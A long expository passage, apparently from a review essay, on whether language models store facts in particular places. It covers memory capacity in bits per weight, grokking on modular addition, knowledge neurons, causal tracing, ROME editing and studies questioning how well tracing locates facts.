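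A rough calculation shows why. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. When the memory receives a key, most of the other pairs each change a wrong answer's score by the product of two such overlaps, about 0.001, and are equally likely to raise or lower it. With 10,000 pairs, these changes largely cancel, leaving a total of about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. The memory therefore answers correctly with ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions.

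A network that stores arbitrary facts efficiently has to mix them in the same weights, which undermines the textbook idea that each fact has its own. In Network A, the small network of Ramsey and colleagues, sharing weights may also have helped it judge sentences it had never seen. Random pairs share weights just as thoroughly, but this doesn't help a network with new pairs, because no pair is any guide to another. Shared weights are therefore poor evidence that a network has a skill.

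Nichani and colleagues then gave two designs for a one-layer transformer that can recall facts. The prompt contains a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital" among irrelevant tokens, and the transformer has to produce the answer, "Paris". In one design, attention finds the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to "Paris". The other design has no MLP. Its attention matrices turn "France" into a mixture of all the answers about France, and "capital" into a mixture of all the capitals. "Paris" is the only answer in both mixtures, so it scores highest.

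Nichani and colleagues trained such transformers and found that the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total number of weights. Attention weights could replace MLP weights, as long as attention had enough of them to pick out the subject and the relation. The mathematics therefore does not require facts to be stored in the MLPs.

### The argument from compression

The strongest argument that facts and skills differ in kind is about how much space they need. If 10,000 people are assigned at random to 128 cities, recording each person's city takes 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128, so the full list takes 70,000 bits. A cleverer method almost certainly won't shorten the list by much, because each of the 2^70,000 possible lists needs its own description and there are too few short descriptions for all of them. Fewer than one list in 2⁹⁹ has a description even 100 bits shorter.

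*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) applies the same count to networks. If a network has W weights of b bits each, the weights have at most 2^(bW) possible settings. To be able to store every assignment of V values to K keys, it needs

bW ≥ K log₂ V

The limit applies to facts drawn at random. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a designer who knew a particular list in advance could build it into the network's architecture and need no weights to store it.

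Addition is different because the column method fits into a few lines of code. A table of all sums of two six-digit numbers, with each entry stored as if it were arbitrary, would take about 17 trillion bits. The table for seven-digit numbers would be more than a hundred times larger, but the code would stay the same. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot add numbers of unlimited length in one pass, but it can implement a rule that covers far more sums than it could store individually.

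The list and the rule differ in kind because only the list grows with the number of cases. Each extra person adds 7 bits to the list, whereas an extra sum adds nothing to the rule. Only the rule extends to new cases, because a short description can cover a case it does not list only if that case depends on the others, and in a random list none does.

But the argument is about the content a network has to learn, and it shows only how large the mechanism must be. A network could keep the 70,000 bits in a separate place for each person or spread the information about each person across all its weights.

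### How much trained networks hold

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits trained transformers store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Together with the choice of pronoun, these details come to 47.6 bits per person. They wrote biographies in varied sentences and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held about 2 bits per weight, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit.

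The result of 2 bits hardly depended on the model's depth or width. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, it also held without any MLP layers, which fits the theory that attention can store facts too. When they saw each fact only 100 times, removing the MLPs reduced their capacity by more than a third, so facts may be easiest to learn in MLPs even if they can also be stored elsewhere.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contains 704 bits. The amount a model memorized rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. Storing each weight at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so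 most of the extra precision did not add capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li count only the bits in the names and attributes, but their models also had to learn the English around them and to connect each attribute with a name across many wordings. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which have no surrounding language, so everything the model learned counts. They also trained for much longer. A model with 6.9 million weights would have seen each string tens of thousands of times if the dataset were just large enough to fill its capacity. These differences probably explain most of the gap, though neither paper tests them separately.

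Other set-ups give different figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per weight in two-layer transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a finished model, and treats this as a lower bound. There is no universal constant, but capacity for arbitrary content repeatedly grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

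A general-purpose model will hold far fewer arbitrary facts than these rates suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when only one training token in eight came from the useful biographies, and each fact was presented 100 times, the model's capacity for those biographies fell to a twentieth of its former level. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up most of a model's capacity, and that the capacity left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights.

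Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the contrast between facts and skills in finished models. Earlier research had found that newer models match the benchmark scores of older ones with fewer and fewer weights, which suggests that developers keep finding ways to compress skills. If facts are incompressible, newer models should not recall more of them than older models of the same size. Li tested models from many developers on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. The benchmark trend implied that accuracy at a given size would improve by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it improved by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

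The argument from compression predicts this result, but the test favours the argument in some ways. Li left out questions whose answers a model could work out, so the result applies to the most arbitrary facts. He also dropped questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered, which would make the link with size look tidier. Developers may also have filled recent training sets with mathematics and code in place of obscure facts, which could keep recall flat even if better compression were possible.

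### Facts that are partly predictable

Most real facts are less arbitrary than those in a random list of cities. Somebody called Giulia Rossi is more likely to live in Rome than in Osaka. If her name narrows the 128 cities down to eight equally likely ones, storing her city takes 3 bits instead of 7. In general, if everything else one knows gives a fact probability p, storing that fact takes −log₂ p bits, which falls to zero as p rises to 1.

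In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, each person's city of work is always the city of their employer's headquarters, so it adds nothing to the 47.6 bits. A network could memorize the city separately for ten million people, or it could learn the headquarters of the 263 employers once and infer each person's city from their employer. In the second case, "She was employed in Menlo Park" would still state a fact, but the network would produce it by applying a rule. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) generalizes the point to any base fact that determines the answers to several questions. Inference reduces the number of independent facts the network has to store, although its memory is still limited.

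Even the artificial facts of Nichani and colleagues have a regular part, because each relation has its own set of possible answers. They trained a simplified model on 16 subjects and four relations. It first learned which answers belong to which relation, and for a time it ignored the subject entirely. A model at this stage, asked for the capital of France, would name a capital, but not necessarily Paris. It later learned which answer belongs to which subject. Only what it learned first would also apply to a new country.

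Morris and colleagues offer a way to divide a single item into two such parts. They measure how many bits it takes to describe the item using a reference model that has learned the general patterns, and how many of those bits the trained model then saves. Only this saving counts as memorization. Their example is a training question that asks for 2¹⁰⁰. The answer has 31 digits, and a measure that ignored arithmetic would count them all as memorized, though a capable model could have calculated them.

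Rules also contain tables, such as the single-digit sums that ACT-R keeps in its declarative memory. So compressibility gives a scale from random assignments to exact rules, and much of what a language model knows will fall between them.

### One task, two mechanisms

A network may use a table even where a short rule exists. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all of the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

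Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network was doing by then. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP parts combine the two numbers by a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

together with the matching formula for the sine. This yields the angle of the sum. Each candidate answer *c* then receives the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is at its maximum when *c* is correct. On a single circle, some wrong candidates score almost as high. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with different values of *k*, and only the correct answer does well on all five. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed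 all the others, it improved slightly.

The table and the rule were in the network at the same time. The researchers tracked the rule during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and tracked the table by measuring how well it did without them. The rule had been developing gradually, well before answers to new pairs improved. Accuracy on new pairs jumped when weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed the memorized table. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicates the result, describes the leftover table as noise that had been interfering with the rule.

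The answers to the training pairs take up about 26,000 bits. The network has more than 200,000 weights, enough at any of the measured rates to store those answers several times over, so lack of space does not explain the change. Song and Ye, who studied the related task of modular division, find that speed matters more. Their larger transformers memorized the data faster than they found a rule, so the table came first. Smaller ones generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the data. The size of the network and the amount of data influence which mechanism appears first, even though the arithmetic is the same.

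*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes research in which some transformers solved modular addition with a different rule, called the "Pizza" algorithm. The circular method itself begins with a lookup, since the network has to store where each of the 113 numbers lies on the circles, but that table is much smaller than one with 12,769 entries.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the change as a move from rote memorization to principled understanding. Even if "understanding" is the wrong word, the network replaced one mechanism with a very different one. This evidence suggests that facts and skills differ in how the network produces an answer, not in whether the subject is geography or arithmetic. Only experiments on large language models can therefore show how they do ordinary sums. Subject matter can still rule out one of the mechanisms.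 A network can handle modular addition with either a table or a rule, but if 10,000 people are assigned to cities at random, it has to memorize the assignments because there is no rule to find.

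## Experiments that locate a fact and then rewrite it

The best support for the view that language models store facts in particular places comes from two-stage experiments. Researchers look for the part of the network that supplies an answer, such as the city where a building stands, and then change the weights there. If the model gives a new answer and otherwise behaves as before, the part they changed appears to be where the fact was stored.

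### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for single facts in BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers, each with an MLP of 3,072 neurons. A neuron here is one key-value entry of the MLP, and its activation measures how strongly its key matches the input.

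For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by its contribution to "Dublin". Let w be the neuron's normal activation, and P(z) the probability of "Dublin" when someone sets that activation to z and changes nothing else. The score is

w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

The paper gives the integral and approximates it in 20 steps. The right-hand side follows from the integral and is easier to read. It is how much switching off this one neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin". Some neurons might score well because of a prompt's wording, so Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept the neurons that scored well on most of them.

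Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That average reflects the researchers' choice of cut-off, which they adjusted until the average lay between two and five. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Some drop was bound to follow, since the researchers had picked neurons whose absence lowers that probability. But the neurons also responded to new text from the web, where their average activation was 0.485 for passages that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 for passages that mentioned Ireland alone.

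Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of the neurons for Ireland's capital therefore seem to serve capitals in general. When Dai and colleagues zeroed the values of the 20 neurons most common among birthplace facts, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the right word) doubled for birthplaces and rose by 1% for other relations.

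"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" rewrote single facts in BERT by editing the neurons linked to each fact, excluding those that many facts of the same relation shared. It subtracted the old answer's vector from the remaining neurons' values and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34% of cases, but never when the same change was made to random neurons.

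The edits succeeded only 34% of the time, which makes them much less reliable than overwriting a row in a table. Silencing the neurons left the right answer with about 70% of its probability, so BERT must have other ways to reach it. Dai and colleagues also examined neurons only at the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. Most of the neurons they found were in the top layers, and these may help to express an answer that the model has already retrieved elsewhere.

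### Three runs with the Space Needle

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched every position and layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

The clean run is an ordinary one in which the researchers save every vector the model computes. For the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model can hardly tell which building the prompt is about. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for a nearly identical prompt, on which the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run has the same noise, but at one position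 and one layer the researchers put the saved clean vector back and let the model continue from there. The effect of that vector is

P("Seattle" with noise and one clean vector) − P("Seattle" with noise)

and a large effect means that this vector alone carries enough information to bring the answer back.

Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. A single clean vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle"), could restore 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there.

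Meng and colleagues then restored either the MLP outputs alone or the attention outputs alone. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. They also restored clean vectors in the lowest layers at the last subject token while holding the later MLPs there to their corrupted outputs, and the clean vectors lost their effect. A clean representation of the subject therefore helped only if the middle MLPs could process it.

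Meng and colleagues took this as a sign of storage because of its timing. A token in GPT-2 XL can draw only on earlier tokens, so "is in downtown" cannot affect the processing at the end of "Needle". What the MLPs add there therefore cannot depend on the question, and the earlier words do not mention Seattle. They proposed that the middle MLPs take in a vector for the subject and add memorized properties of that subject, and that attention later copies the properties relevant to the question to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact.

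The model has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into the name of one building, and the tracing results could also reflect the middle MLPs helping with this step. Causal tracing cannot distinguish a vector that already contains Seattle from one that only identifies the Space Needle well enough for later layers to find Seattle, because restoring either would recover the answer.

The location is also less precise than a peak at one layer suggests. Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, and Hase and colleagues found that the effect grows with the number of layers restored together. Recalling a typical fact therefore seems to involve several MLPs.

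### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test the storage hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into one MLP. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), needs a key and a value. The key is the MLP's internal activity at the last subject token, averaged over short random texts that end in "the Space Needle". An optimizer finds the value by searching for an output vector that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "The Space Needle is a". The rank-one update then writes this pair into the matrix, using keys from ordinary Wikipedia text to represent the old associations it should preserve.

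They tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. Each comes with paraphrases and with ten prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, such as other landmarks in Seattle. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, in per cent:

| Method | New answer beats old | Also on paraphrases | Similar subjects keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
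| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on the new statement, also moved many of Seattle's other landmarks. ROME left them almost as they were. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine, yet it still described Robert Millikan, a scientist unconnected with the edit, as an astronomer, as it had before. (Millikan was a physicist, but that mistake was the model's own.)

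The scoring is lenient because an edit counts as a success whenever the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if both are improbable. In 22% of cases, the unedited model already assigned the false answer a higher probability, so there was no correct fact to replace. Even so, ROME comes much closer than fine-tuning to changing only one item, which is what the separability test requires.

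Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at each combination of layer and token. The edits carried over best to paraphrases when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, close to the peak in the tracing results. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

But ROME does not check whether the matrix stores "Seattle". It uses an optimizer to find a vector that makes the later layers output "Paris", and it would run the same search if the model had stored the Space Needle's location somewhere else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba (2024)*, which applies ROME to a language model that is not a transformer, starts from the premise that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. If so, a new fact can be written into a matrix that never held the old one.

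### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages across facts, and two averages can peak in the same layers even if tracing predicts nothing about any particular fact. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, a fact that traces to layer 18 should be easier to rewrite at layer 18 than at layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion weights, using 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly.

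Many of these facts traced to layers outside the range of 4 to 9 that ROME and its successor edit in GPT-J. (The successor, MEMIT, spreads a change over several layers so that it can write many facts at once.) Some traced to layers 1 to 3, others to layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues edited each fact in nine different layers and measured success by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.01 to 0.97, for example, scores 0.97.

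At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. It should have been clearly positive if tracing had located the facts. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These last figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% is therefore presumably the difference between the last layer and all the others, and tracing has little left to predict when nearly every edit succeeds. But the result also holds on paraphrases, where there is more room for failure. There, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 points. The result also holds for a different way of locating facts (setting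 clean vectors to zero), for a second set of facts and for GPT-2 XL.

Most facts may be so spread out that an edit to any layer would hit part of them. Hase and colleagues therefore looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points there. The count of 74 is a poor estimate of how many facts have a single location. Because they restored five neighbouring layers at a time, one decisive MLP would show up in about five readings, but their rule for a concentrated fact allowed at most four.

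They also suspected that inserting a false answer was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. So they devised four other versions of the editing problem and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Their example prompt is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

| Version | What the edit should make GPT-J do | Most that tracing adds, in points |
|---|---|---|
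| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Stop answering "Spain" | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Answer "Spain" with more confidence | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies tracing's own set-up, but even there it would have been better to ignore the tracing results when choosing a layer. The failure on erasure is the most striking, because deleting something would seem to require knowing where it is. But an edit counts as "erasure" here if it lowers the probability of "Spain", which it can do by adding something that hides the answer, without removing anything.

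### Overriding a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing reveal different things about a model, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds the vectors that carry information about the answer while the model processes the prompt, whereas editing finds places where changing the weights can alter the output. The researchers write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit to one layer can override what the model gathers over five or ten others.

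An edit could override a stored fact without erasing it, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the model's output depends on the total. Suppose the layers that recall Seattle together add 5 to its score, and an edited MLP elsewhere adds 20 to the score for Paris. The model outputs "Paris", though the mechanism that contributed the 5 is still intact. Similarly, an engineer could make a calculator print 86 for 37 + 48 without changing the circuit that adds.

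Hase and colleagues would still find it surprising if a fact could enter at almost any layer, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. They cite an earlier study of reordered transformers as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, and based their conjecture about the middle MLPs partly on it. Both readings could be right if neighbouring layers are interchangeable and distant ones are not.

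Hase and colleagues accept one part of the original finding, that ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens, as predicted from tracing. They point out, however, that nobody had yet checked this for individual facts. The evidence that something important happens when the model processes the last subject token is therefore stronger than the evidence that it happens in any particular layer.

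*Mechanistic Unlearning (2024)* offers a different explanation of the mismatch. It separates the parts that look up a fact and add the subject's attributes to its vector from the parts that later extract the answer. It reports that edits guided by causal tracing change a larger share of the extraction parts than of the lookup parts, and argues that this makes the edits less robust. If that is right, facts do have a location and tracing tends to miss it. But this comparison assumes the paper's division between lookup and extraction, so it can't confirm that the division is correct.

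A more recent result partly supports tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* studied models that fill in masked tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. The paper reports that this relation depends on the model, and its editing layers were chosen by trying them out. The correlation is also across layers, like the comparison Meng and colleagues made, so it does not show that tracing can pick the right layer for an individual fact, which Hase and colleagues had tested.

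*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) argues that tracing takes a lot of computation and is hard to justify if the aim is to edit. It also notes that researchers have mostly edited MLPs, despite evidence that attention holds a substantial share of the facts. That evidence would agree with the results of Nichani and colleagues, whose small transformers could store facts in either attention or MLPs.

### Edits at random places

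Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much an edit proves even when it works perfectly. They tested truthfulness, meaning whether a model avoids popular misconceptions when it answers the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, the units that work in parallel in the attention part of each layer.

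An earlier method had picked out 16 of these heads because a simple classifier could use their outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those outputs made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did far better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect, which initially suggested that truthfulness was located in particular heads.

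They then replaced the fixed vector with the best small change that training could find. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful, but it often worked just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five were as effective as training the whole model, though the classifier had not done well on any of those five.

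This does not show that an edit at a random place in the network could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Truthfulness is a tendency that affects every answer, unlike the location of one building, and the edits were to attention heads instead of MLPs. In both cases, though, a successful edit at one place supports a claim about location only if equally good edits elsewhere fail. The fixed vector seemed to meet this condition, but only because it was a poor edit. ROME's optimizer is much closer to the trained edits than to the fixed vector, so its success in nearly every layer of GPT-J is now to be expected.

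### Recalled, inferred and guessed answers

Another weakness of causal tracing is that a model can complete a factual statement correctly without having memorized the fact. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorized where she was born, or it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, which the earlier tracing studies had relied on. The model had probably used this sort of shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it was unlikely to have memorized the answer.

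PRISM, a new collection of prompts, separates the cases into four sets. An answer counted as exact recall if it was correct, stayed among the model's top three choices over at least five wordings, concerned a well-known subject and showed no sign of a shortcut. The heuristic set used invented people whose names hinted at an answer, because the model could not have memorized anything about them. Guesses were answers of the right type that didn't stay consistent when the prompt was reworded. The fourth set held ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact.

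In GPT-2 XL, each of the four sets gave a different tracing pattern. Exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token, as Meng and colleagues had found. For heuristics, no position was decisive. For guesses and ordinary sentences, the important MLPs were in late layers at the end of the prompt. Two Llama 2 models showed the same patterns. Using the tracing results for a single prompt, a small classifier identified the prompt's set 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

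Saynova and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of answers from exact recall, heuristics and guesses. The average showed the familiar peak, although two of the three groups did not show it on their own. An average can therefore make it seem that a model retrieves facts in one way when it does so for only a minority of its answers.

PRISM supports the storage view more than it undermines it. The peak was weak or absent where there was nothing to recall and clearest where the model had most probably memorized the answer. The peak also differed between kinds of processing within one subject matter. The rule "People with Korean-sounding names live in Korea" applies to any number of new people, so by the reach test it is closer to a skill than to a fact, even though it answers the same questions as a memorized fact.

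Fame is a confounding factor, though, because the subjects in the exact-recall set are well known and those in the heuristics set do not exist. So the peak could still mark the point where the model recognizes a familiar name. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also contains only 191 facts, and Saynova and colleagues admit that their filters miss some shortcuts.

Hase and colleagues also took the facts they traced from CounterFact, and filtered them only by whether GPT-J answered correctly. Some of the scatter in their tracing results may therefore come from answers that GPT-J had inferred or guessed. This could explain why so many facts seemed to sit outside the expected layers, but not why edits at layer 6 worked on them anyway.

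### Paraphrases, consequences and side effects

If an edit only overrides the old answer, the old answer should come back when the override fails. Researchers began to look for this once they tested edits more strictly than CounterFact does. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models (2025)* puts distracting text before the edited prompt, lets the model write up to 50 tokens, and counts the edit as a success only if the new answer appears in the output and the old one doesn't. The paper adopted this rule because edited models sometimes give the new answer and then revert to the old one, which shows that they still have the old knowledge.

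*Is Model Editing Built on Sand? (2025)* tested edited models on negated sentences. After an edit that changes a person's native language to English, the model should not complete "Her native language is not" with "English". The edited models often did, and the paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts. On this account, the edit links a name to a word without changing what the model represents about the person. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to unedited facts, because language models can make the same mistake about those.

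Even with CounterFact's lenient scoring, the edits work in only one direction. After Meng and colleagues changed where GPT-2 XL places the Space Needle, they needed a second edit to change how it completes a sentence that names the city and leaves out the landmark. They infer that the model stores the two directions separately. By Egan's standard for beliefs, an edit that made the model believe the Space Needle is in Paris would have changed both completions.

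An edit can also change more than it should. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's profession, the model's text gave him a colleague and an invention to match, and Meng and colleagues warn that such additions are plausible guesses with no basis in evidence. They also describe "essence drift", in which editing one property of a subject changes what the subject is. For example, the model may describe an island as a university campus after an edit to its location. Hase and colleagues measured how much edits disturbed the model's other descriptions of a subject. They found less disturbance from edits to later layers, although most of their other measures favoured earlier ones. Earlier edits may cause more disturbance because they alter the subject's vector before many later layers use it.

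Damage also builds up over many edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing (2025)* tested edited models on ordinary questions and graded their answers by the usual standards for question-answering systems. Success rates were well below the published ones, and the methods failed catastrophically when the researchers made many edits one after another. This would be expected from interference between pairs that share a matrix, whereas a thousand rows of a database can be overwritten without this problem.

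*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs (2025)* shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a trace in the weights that can be used to identify which layer was edited and which relation was changed. This suggests that ROME does not store a fact the way training does, although a single large change could stand out even if it stored the fact in the same way.

### What the mismatch can prove

The result from Hase and colleagues is not evidence that models have no stored facts and that recall is one distributed computation, as critics of the storage view sometimes argue, because a database could produce the same result. Suppose an operator leaves the table of capitals unchanged but inserts a small program somewhere between the table and the screen that changes "Paris" to "Lyon" whenever the query is about France. The program works equally well at any point along the way. The database stores every fact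 in its own row, yet anyone who compared the success of these insertions with the position of France's row would find no correlation.

The mismatch means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. The 34% success rate of the knowledge neurons and ROME's near-perfect scores show only that editing a certain place can control an answer. The evidence that recall involves several layers comes from tracing, where restoring more MLPs brings back more of the answer. This result is compatible with a fact stored in parts.

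Editing shows that a model's answer about one subject can change, across most simple rewordings, while its answers about similar subjects mostly stay the same. This is some evidence of separability, but it lacks a comparison with skills. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical or logical knowledge. If ROME could make a model answer 86 to "37 + 48 =" without affecting its answer to 37 + 49, then answers that the model calculates could be edited just as cleanly. Removing a fact would be better evidence of storage than replacing it. After a change at the supposed location, no wording, context or indirect question should bring back "Seattle". Some edited models fail this test because they revert to their old answers within 50 tokens.

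## Experiments that follow recall through the layers

An edit can work in a layer that had no part in storing the fact, so studying recall requires examining an unedited model as it retrieves a fact. Several groups have done this by blocking, copying or measuring the vectors inside a model as it completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their results are also relevant to the objection that recall takes too many steps to count as lookup.

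### From the subject to the last token

The model has to produce "Apple" at the last token, "by", but the company's name comes earlier, and only attention can carry information between the two positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, selectively blocked this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. To block attention, they set the score behind an attention weight to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. Information blocked in one layer can still get through in the next, so they blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

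Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words, which express the relation, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before it receives the crucial information about the subject.

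By then, the vector at the end of the subject's name has changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues treated it as if it were the last layer's output and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list at layer 40 includes "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens also appear among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's token vectors before any layer has run, it is only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

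The count measures associations, which need not be true. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Still, the name has gained a lot of relevant material, apparently from the early MLPs. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position to zero, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

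In the last step, the model picks out one item. For 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer was the top-scoring token in the vector that attention added to the last token in at least one layer. The same was true of the MLPs at the last token for only 31.3% of prompts. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000, so attention does more than copy the top-scoring token there.

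GPT-2 XL first retrieves facts about Beats Music, and attention heads then select its owner, but these heads also store some of the facts. When attention extracted the answer, a head's own weights linked a token of the subject's name to that answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads held such links, and some held hundreds each. The check is approximate, because it applies a head's weights to the raw token vectors instead of the enriched ones that the head receives. But if it is roughly right, removing a fact from the early MLPs might leave part of it in the attention heads.

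Saynova and colleagues later found signs of shortcuts in many of the GPT-2 XL prompts. The three-step account therefore describes an average over memorized facts and answers the model had inferred or guessed.

### Sums of weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda looked more closely at what arrives at the last token in *Summing Up The Facts* (2023). They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The layers only add to the residual stream, and the step from there to the token scores is nearly linear. One can therefore calculate how much each attention head adds to the score for "Italy" or "Spain", and how much of that comes from each word the head attends to.

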